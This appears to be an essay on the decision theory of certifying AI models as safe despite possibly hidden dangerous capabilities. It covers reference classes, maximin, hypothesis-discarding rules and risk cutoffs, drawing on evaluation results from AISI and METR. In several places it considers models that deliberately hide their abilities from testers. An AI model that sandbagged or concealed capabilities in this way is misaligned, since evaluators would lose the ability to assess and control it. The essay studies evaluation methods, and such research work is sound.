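A life insurer can group the same customer with people her age, with smokers or with mountaineers, and each group has a different death rate. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which group to use the reference-class problem. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it affects nearly every account of probability, including those that don't define probability as a frequency. He proposed treating conditional probabilities as basic. On that view, a model has a probability of a large gap only relative to a class it belongs to. The evaluator still has to choose which class to base the decision on.

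The candidates for comparison include models from the same developer, models of the same size and models trained by the same method. The choice can matter a lot. In Starace's results, Opus 4.7 had a gap of 28 points on the harder questions. The other two companies' flagship models had gaps of 6 and 17 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same developer, had a gap of 22. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the data suggested the opposite. The gap depended more on the developer than on the level of capability, though five models from three companies provide only weak evidence of a general pattern.

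Narrowing the class makes its members more alike but leaves fewer of them. Three close relatives give a bound of 25%, and 19 distant ones give 5%. A worst-case evaluator who can't justify any one class would have to use the one with the highest bound. The narrowest class contains only the new model, so n is 0 and the bound is 1/(0 + 1), or 100%. An evaluator who allows every class is therefore left with the vacuous beliefs that the record was meant to replace.

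### When newer models are different

Exchangeability fails if newer models gain more from extra computing, as AISI found in cybersecurity. If each model's gap is the largest of some number of random draws, and each new model gets 10% more draws than the one before, the chance that the newest model has the largest gap is its share of all the draws. After 19 earlier models, this chance is 10.7% instead of 5%, and it stays above 1/11 however long the record grows. With the losses used earlier, even a trend this small would permanently block certification.

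The trend doesn't always run in that direction. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally gained less from dividing a fixed budget among ten separate attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Estimates based on earlier models could therefore understate what newer models gain from long runs and overstate what they gain from repeated short ones.

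An evaluator could try to remove the trend by choosing a better scale. When AISI raised its token budget twentyfold, one recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, while the horizon at the frontier rose from 2 hours to 14. The second gap is more than three times the first in hours, but the two are close as ratios, at about 6 and 7. But this correction assumes that the past pattern will continue. AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 significantly outperformed the trend it had fitted to earlier models' cyber horizons, and that it couldn't yet tell whether this was an isolated break or a new, faster trend. Those horizons measure demonstrated capability, but there is little reason to expect headroom to follow a more regular trend.

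METR relied on a trend of this kind in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It extrapolated time horizons aggressively over the next six months and judged that further development would pose low risk if trends held, but said it could not rule out "significant trend-breaks", for example after an algorithmic breakthrough. METR also based its judgment on the model's written reasoning and on what OpenAI told it about training and elicitation.

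### When an imperfect class beats none

Defenders of the method can reply that every forecast depends on some imperfect comparison, and that an evaluator who rejects them all is left with guesswork or vacuous beliefs. The reply works if the evaluator can limit how likely the new model is to be a different kind of case. Suppose they put that chance at no more than δ, and assume the worst whenever it happens. If only a record-breaking gap would be dangerous, the upper probability of danger is

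δ + (1 − δ)/(n + 1)

With 19 earlier models, this is below 1/11 as long as δ is less than about 4.3%. For a tolerance of 1%, δ must be below 1%, and no number of earlier models can make up for a higher value.

A low δ is easiest to defend when a developer makes a modest update to an existing model, keeps the weights on its own servers and worries mainly about misuse by people. In that case, researchers will have tried much the same elicitation on the earlier models as attackers will try on the new one. A low δ is much harder to defend after a change in training method. It is hardest to defend if the new model might hide its abilities on purpose, because small gaps in models with no tendency to hide anything are weak evidence about a model with that tendency.

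Past gaps can also serve the more modest purpose of helping developers decide how early to add protections. Davidson and colleagues suggest adding them before a model reaches the level considered dangerous, and past gaps are a sensible guide to how far below that level to start.

Certification under maximin is more demanding. Unless the evaluator has grounds to exclude the hypothesis that the new model is unlike all its predecessors, the ambiguity set includes it and δ equals 1. Even a long record of earlier models then has no effect on the decision.

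## Discarding implausible hypotheses

Many of the hypotheses that block certification are far-fetched, such as that a capability could escape ten years of testing and still be easy for attackers to use, or that a new model has nothing in common with earlier ones. An evaluator can't refute these hypotheses, but could set them aside as implausible and apply maximin to the rest. Gardiner limited maximin to realistic outcomes for the same reason. Decision theorists have proposed sharper tests, based on how well a hypothesis fits the data, how much confidence the evaluator has in it, or how probable it was to begin with.

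### Fit to the data

In *Learning Under Ambiguity*, Epstein and Schneider (2007) model people who discard theories that explain the data badly. After each result, these people compare every theory with the one that made the results so far most probable. They keep a theory if it made those results at least α times as probable as the best theory did, where α is a threshold between 0 and 1, and they apply Bayes' rule only to the theories they keep. Because they compare every theory again each time, a discarded theory can return.

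Suppose each theory is definite: either the model is safe, or it is dangerous with a particular discovery rate λ. Safety fits a run of failures perfectly, and a dangerous hypothesis gives t days of failure a probability of e^(−λt), so the evaluator keeps it if

λ ≤ ln(1/α) / t

With α = 0.05 and 100 days of failure, the right-hand side is about 0.03. The evaluator discards every dangerous hypothesis with a discovery rate above this limit and none below it. After ten years of failure, the limit falls to about 0.0008, but it never reaches zero.

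The discarded hypotheses are those on which the capability was easy to find, and these never blocked certification. A capability that is hard enough to elicit fits a run of failures almost as well as safety does. No threshold α gives a sensible amount of testing. At α = 0.99, the evaluator still keeps every rate λ below about 0.0001 after 100 days. At α = 1, only the best-fitting hypothesis survives, so if a hidden capability must have λ above zero, a single day of failure leaves only safety and the evaluator certifies the model at once.

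The test works better when the problem comes from the prior. In the full version, a theory also includes a prior, and its fit is an average over the possibilities the prior allows. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the prior probability of danger can be anything below 1. A theory with prior p then assigns probability p·e^(−λt) + 1 − p to t days of failure. With α = 0.05, every prior passes for the first 29 days. After that, the evaluator starts discarding the most pessimistic priors and eventually keeps only those up to about 95%. The upper probability of danger drops to 19% by day 46 and below 1% by day 76, whereas ordinary updating would leave it at 1 indefinitely.

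If λ is unknown, this no longer works. Under a theory that combines a prior of 50% with a rate close to zero, failure is almost certain, so the theory passes any threshold below 1 however long testing lasts.

Comparing fit works well against hypotheses that require a long run of coincidences. In one of Epstein and Schneider's examples, a person draws one ball from each of many urns. Each urn holds five balls, one of which has the same unknown colour in every urn. A different administrator picks the other four for each urn, including at least one black and one white. If 60% of the draws are black, the fixed ball may be black and the others evenly mixed on average. It could instead be white, but only if every administrator put in three black balls, and the person eventually discards this explanation. A hidden capability with a very low λ requires no such coincidence, because it would normally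 produce failures.

Epstein and Schneider prove that beliefs settle on one answer in the long run, but their conditions include that the list of possible answers is finite and that every prior that gives the true answer any weight gives it at least some minimum. Rates that run down to zero break the first condition. An evaluator could make the list finite by choosing a lowest rate, such as 0.001, and a threshold of 0.05 would then remove the last dangerous hypothesis after a little over eight years. But the evaluator would have to defend that lowest rate like any other floor on λ.

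### Confidence and stakes

Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1982), in *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*, suggested ranking probability distributions by their "epistemic reliability", which depends on the quality of the information behind them. The decision maker drops the distributions below a chosen level of reliability and applies maximin to the rest. Raising that level increases the risk of dropping the correct distribution. An evaluator could use this method to keep a discovery rate that experience with similar models supports, and drop one that fits the data perfectly but has no other support.

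In *Confidence and decision* (2013), the decision theorist Brian Hill ties the choice of level to what is at stake. He represents a person's beliefs by nested sets of distributions. The larger the set, the vaguer its answers and the more confidence the person has in them. When the stakes are higher, the person uses a larger set. In the version Hill works out in detail, the stakes of an option depend on its worst consequence, and the person applies maximin to the set that corresponds to those stakes.

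In his example, a governor must price bets on an urn of a million red and blue balls. The governor is certain that between one and 10,000 of the balls are red, and his advisers estimate that no more than ten are. One bet pays $10,000 if a blue ball is drawn and costs $1 million if a red one is. Trusting his advisers, he values it at $9,989.90 and accepts. A second bet multiplies both amounts by a thousand. With so much at stake, he ignores the estimate and uses only what he is certain of, which allows up to a 1% chance of red. The bet's worst expected value is then −$100,000, so he declines.

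Ordinary maximin can't make the choice depend on the size of the stakes, because multiplying every payoff by a thousand leaves its ranking of the options unchanged. In the stopping model, only the ratio B/L matters for choosing between certification and refusal. Under Hill's rule, the size of the stakes matters too. Suppose priors go up to 50% and testing is free. If little is at stake, an evaluator might rely on the judgment that λ is at least 0.1, and certifying would beat refusing after about 23 days of unsuccessful testing. With more at stake, they might trust only a floor of 0.01, which would take about 230 days. If the stakes are so high that they rely only on λ being above zero, they never certify.

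In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, Hill (2018) allows for sets this wide. He suggests that someone facing an urn with an unknown mix of colours might consider every probability from 0 to 1 when billions of dollars are at stake but use a single probability when the stake is a few dollars. He sees this as an advantage over ordinary maximin, which is equally cautious in both cases. For capability testing this is awkward, because the rule is most likely to become degenerate for the catastrophes that evaluators worry about most. The governor is at least certain of the limit of 10,000 red balls, whereas evaluators have no comparable certainty about λ.

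Hill's rule allows even the largest set to exclude some possibilities, though, and good evidence can supply useful limits at high levels of confidence. Climate scientists already publish judgments graded by confidence. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, cites an assessment of climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The assessment gives a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and virtual certainty that the figure is above 1.5°C.

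Evaluators could get something similar from practice exercises with hidden abilities. The table extends the earlier example, in which testers found the ability within ten days in all five exercises. For several confidence levels, it gives the lower bound on λ and how long testers would then need to test the real model to bring a prior of 50% down to 1%.

| Confidence | Floor on λ | Days of failure needed |
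|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.080 | 58 |
| 99% | 0.051 | 91 |
| 99.9% | 0.029 | 159 |
| 99.9999% | 0.0065 | 705 |

Here, higher stakes make testing longer but not endless. But the figures depend on the real model hiding its abilities no better than the practice models do. An evaluator who is only 95% sure of that can't have 99.9% confidence in any of these floors. If the stakes require 99.9% confidence, the set has to include every rate above zero again. The evaluator can avoid this by capping the required confidence at 95%, however high the stakes, but that abandons the principle behind the rule.

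Hill (2019), in *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, also proposes a way of learning that avoids some of the difficulties of starting from complete ignorance. Under his proposal, a person who receives new information keeps the conditional beliefs they hold most confidently and gives up those they hold less confidently. An evaluator who was already confident that 100 days of failure would make danger unlikely could therefore act on that belief on day 100. But an evaluator with no idea how hard the capability is to find has little reason to hold that belief confidently.

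### Prior weight

An evaluator can also drop hypotheses because they are improbable. Of the three approaches, only this one directly discounts the hypothesis that a capability is implausibly well hidden. That hypothesis is consistent with every failed test, but the evaluator may give it little weight from the start.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised AI agent that discards implausible hypotheses before planning for the worst case. The agent starts with a prior over a list of world-models, which are complete hypotheses about how its surroundings respond to its actions. At each step it ranks them by current probability and keeps the most probable ones, stopping once their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case expected reward across the models it kept.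 It lets a mentor, perhaps a human, act instead when its own worst-case reward is zero, and may also do so when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

The paper proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an unprecedented event on its own initiative. The chance that it ever does so is at most

(1 − β) / w

where w is the prior weight of one pessimistic world-model. In that model, everything works as it really does until the event happens, after which the reward is zero for ever. If w is one in a million and the designers want the chance to be below 1%, they need a β above 0.99999999. The guarantee holds only if the true world-model is on the agent's list and the event is simple enough for the models on the list to detect. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

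Until the event happens, the pessimistic world-model makes exactly the same predictions as the true one, so no observation can lower its weight relative to the truth. The proof relies on this fact, and Cohen and Hutter want the pessimistic model to stay in the group because it stops the agent from trying something disastrous for the first time. The same fact is a problem in capability testing, where the corresponding hypothesis would permanently block certification. Cohen and Hutter's agent still makes progress because it has a mentor to imitate. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking for help, although the paper gives no limit on how long that takes, and the full calculation is far beyond any real computer.

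The stopping model shows how the choice of β matters. Suppose an evaluator gives these weights to four hypotheses:

- The model is safe: 50%.
- It is dangerous and λ is 0.1: 40%.
- It is dangerous and λ is 0.01: 9%.
- It is dangerous and no test can reveal the capability: 1%.

With β = 95%, the group at first contains the top three hypotheses, so its worst case is a dangerous model. After 171 days of failed tests, the hypothesis that the model is safe has more than 95% of the weight by itself, and the evaluator certifies the model. The failed tests don't count against the undetectable capability, but its weight is too small to affect this decision. With β = 99%, the evaluator never certifies the model, because the undetectable capability's share of the weight rises to about 2% as failed tests rule out competing hypotheses.

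In this example, the evaluator certifies exactly when the total probability of danger falls below 1 − β. An evaluator with a single prior would use the same simple tolerance rule, so the worst-case language adds nothing. An evaluator who could defend those four weights would have no reason to adopt maximin.

One reply is that rough weights are enough. With β = 95%, the evaluator would eventually certify even if the undetectable capability started with 2.6% of the weight rather than 1%, as long as the hypothesis that the model is safe kept its 50%. An upper limit of 2.6% is easier to defend than a full prior. But the limit is still a judgment, and failed tests can't support it because they only raise the undetectable capability's share of the weight.

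### How small is negligible?

Some philosophers hold that people may ignore any sufficiently improbable outcome, however bad it would be. Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022) motivates the idea with the example of a stranger who demands your wallet and threatens to start a nuclear war if you refuse. You don't believe him, but you can't rule out the war. If its chance is one in a billion and it would kill several billion people, the expected death toll from keeping your wallet is several people. A critic could use the same reasoning to oppose any AI model, by describing a hidden capability terrible enough to outweigh its improbability.

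The proposal to ignore very improbable outcomes dates from 1714, when Nicolaus Bernoulli applied it to the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the expected prize, so the total is infinite, though the player will probably win $4 or less. Ignoring very long runs of tails makes the expected prize modest. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, Bradley Monton defended a version of this strategy in 2019 as "Nicolausian discounting".

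There is no agreed probability below which a hypothesis can be discarded. A *Summary* of the philosopher Petra Kosonen's work lists cutoffs of 1 in 10,000 from Buffon and 1 in 144,768 from Condorcet, and quotes Monton's view that the cutoff is "subjective within reason". Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* derives a cutoff of about 1 in 2 quadrillion from Monton's willingness to pay $50 to play the St. Petersburg game.

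If λ is known, even a large disagreement about the cutoff has a much smaller effect on testing time. With λ = 0.1 per day and a prior of 50%, the probability of danger falls below Buffon's cutoff after about 92 days of failure and below Monton's after about 352, so cutoffs that differ by a factor of 200 billion change the testing time less than fourfold. But failed tests don't lower the probability of an undetectable capability, so it can be discarded only if its prior is already below the cutoff. A prior of 1% is 100 times too high even for Buffon's cutoff.

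A hypothesis that starts below the cutoff may later rise above it. Suppose the hypothesis that the system is safe has a probability of 50%, and the hypothesis that it has an undetectable dangerous capability has a probability of 0.8 in 10,000, just under Buffon's cutoff. As tests find nothing and rule out the detectable dangers, the probability of the undetectable one doubles to 1.6 in 10,000. An evaluator who reapplies the cutoff after each result can then no longer discard it, and so can't certify the system as safe.

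Defenders of cutoffs have several answers to the charge that any cutoff is arbitrary. Martin Smith treats the cutoff as an input to the decision, which people can adjust to match their firm judgments about particular cases. Some risk managers base it on the background level of similar risks in daily life, although that level varies by time and place, and people don't always ignore risks that low. Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that every practical norm needs some tolerance. For example, a builder who needs a board 10.5 cm wide can accept one that is 2 mm off.

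The builder, however, knows why 2 mm makes no difference. An evaluator has a similar reason to ignore a small probability if the possible loss, L, has a limit. With L = 1,100, a danger with a probability of 1 in 10,000 adds only 0.11 units to the expected loss, far less than the 100 units lost by refusing. If nobody can put a limit on L, the evaluator cannot use this reasoning to ignore any fixed probability, however small.

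Rethink Priorities prefers to defend discarding remote possibilities by pointing to the limits of evidence. Evidence about them is often too coarse to distinguish a probability of one in a billion from zero, just as a ruler marked only in centimetres can't distinguish 10.4 cm from 10.6 cm. When people can't tell such probabilities apart, they may be entitled to treat them all as zero. The cutoff then depends on the quality of the evidence rather than on personal preference.

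The argument is uncomfortable to apply to capability testing, because the evidence can be too coarse to separate a dangerous model from a safe one. A dangerous model with λ = 0.0001 has a 99% chance of failing for 100 days, compared with 100% for a safe one. That similarity is no reason to assume the model is safe. Rethink Priorities accepts that rounding down looks reckless when the danger is all on one side, and suggests acting on a higher probability if underestimating it would be worse than overestimating it. This is usually true of certification, since L is much larger than B. Rounding down is easier to defend when every option carries a similar remote danger, as could be the case if refusing the model also risks a catastrophe.

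### Splitting one danger into many

Whether a possibility falls below a cutoff can depend on how finely someone describes it. Martin Smith imagines drilling into a wall when one house in 10,000 has asbestos, half of it blue and half brown. With a cutoff of 1 in 15,000, the driller has to consider the risk if asbestos is listed as a single possibility. If blue and brown asbestos are listed separately, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000, so the driller can ignore both. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* gives a more extreme case, in which someone divides the risk of a catastrophic pandemic by the hour and ignores the risk in every hour.

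The probability of a hidden capability can easily be split in the same way. If there is a 1% chance that one of 1,000 untried techniques would reveal it, and each is equally likely to be the right one, each has a probability of 1 in 100,000. An evaluator using Buffon's cutoff would ignore them all.

A cutoff could instead compare each possibility with the most probable one. Martin Smith notes that this guarantees that at least one possibility remains, but if all are about equally improbable, none are discarded.

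The group in Cohen and Hutter's method is less vulnerable to splitting, because the hypotheses outside it have a total probability below 1 − β. But the verdict can still depend on how the evaluator describes safety. Suppose β is 95%, and the evaluator assigns a 96% probability to the model being safe and 4% to it being dangerous. If safety is a single hypothesis, it fills the group by itself and the evaluator certifies the model. If the evaluator instead divides safety into 96 hypotheses of 1% each, according to which harmless skills the model has, danger becomes the most probable single hypothesis, so it enters the group first and blocks certification.

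Kosonen discusses tail discounting, which ranks outcomes from best to worst and ignores only the extreme ends. Every version of a catastrophe lies at the same end, so splitting the catastrophe into more specific outcomes doesn't change whether it is ignored. According to the *Summary*, this method wouldn't ignore the risk of extinction, provided its total probability is above the cutoff. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2022) describes a similar method that caps extreme values instead of deleting them.

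Trimming can still understate the worst losses. Suppose certifying a model has a 0.5% chance of the usual loss of 1,100 and a 0.01% chance of a loss of a million. The expected loss is 105.5, so refusing is better. With a cutoff of 0.1%, the evaluator trims the million to 1,100, which lowers the expected loss to about 5.6 and makes certifying appear better.

### When ignored risks add up

Risks that are negligible one at a time may not be negligible together. In a case that Rethink Priorities takes from Richard Yetter Chappell and Kosonen, an asteroid is about to destroy all life. People could build a billion missiles, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting it. Anyone who ignores chances below 1 in 100 million will build none, even though the billion missiles together would have a 63% chance of success if their chances are independent.

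Certification can go wrong in the same way. A regulator who ignored a 1 in 10,000 chance of danger in each of 1,000 models would have almost a 10% chance of certifying at least one dangerous model. Tail discounting and the method from Cohen and Hutter's group both limit the risk that an evaluator ignores in a single decision, but neither limits the total across decisions. The regulator could divide the tolerance among the models and ignore only chances below 1 in 10 million. At λ = 0.1 and a prior of 50%, that raises the testing time from about 92 days to 161. If λ is unknown, the lower threshold makes an undetectable capability harder to ignore.

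The table compares the tests on these points. All of them need a cutoff that somebody has to choose.

| Test | Can it remove a very low λ? | Does splitting leave it unchanged? | Does it limit the total risk ignored in one decision? | Does it need prior weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the data | No | Yes, for definite theories | Only if danger was not too likely at the start | No |
| Confidence that rises with stakes | Only if the evidence supports a floor at the required level | Yes | Only if confidence has a numerical meaning | No, a ranking is enough |
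| Cutoff for each hypothesis | Yes, if it stays below the cutoff | No | No | Yes |
| Smallest group holding a share β | Yes, if safety can reach a share of β | No, though the risk ignored stays below 1 − β | Yes | Yes |
| Tail discounting | Yes, if the total danger can fall below the cutoff | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tail discounting handles splitting and accumulation best, but it requires a total probability of danger. An evaluator with priors up to 50% and no floor on λ has only an upper bound on that probability, 50%, which is above any reasonable cutoff.

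### Judging by what is normal

Martin Smith proposes a test of plausibility that doesn't use probability. He starts with a lottery in which someone draws a ticket from a barrel, and an innocent person dies if the ticket is the marked one. With enough blank tickets, this death is less probable than a fatal accident on a short drive to the pharmacy. Most people would make the drive to cure a friend's headache, but would never agree to the lottery for the same purpose.

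Smith argues that a fatal accident requires something to go wrong, such as the brakes failing, whereas drawing the marked ticket would be as normal as drawing any other. He measures "normic risk" by how abnormal an outcome would be, given the evidence. A danger that could happen in several ways is only as abnormal as the most normal of them, so splitting it into separate cases doesn't remove the risk.

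On this view, an evaluator should not ignore a capability that a better tool or a larger token budget would reveal, because testers have missed such capabilities before without anything unusual happening. A capability that testers would miss for ten years but attackers could find in a week seems to need a special explanation, such as stolen weights or a model that hides what it can do. An evaluator who sees no sign of either might treat such a capability as too abnormal to consider. But people know from long experience what a normal drive is like, and they have much less experience with new kinds of AI models.
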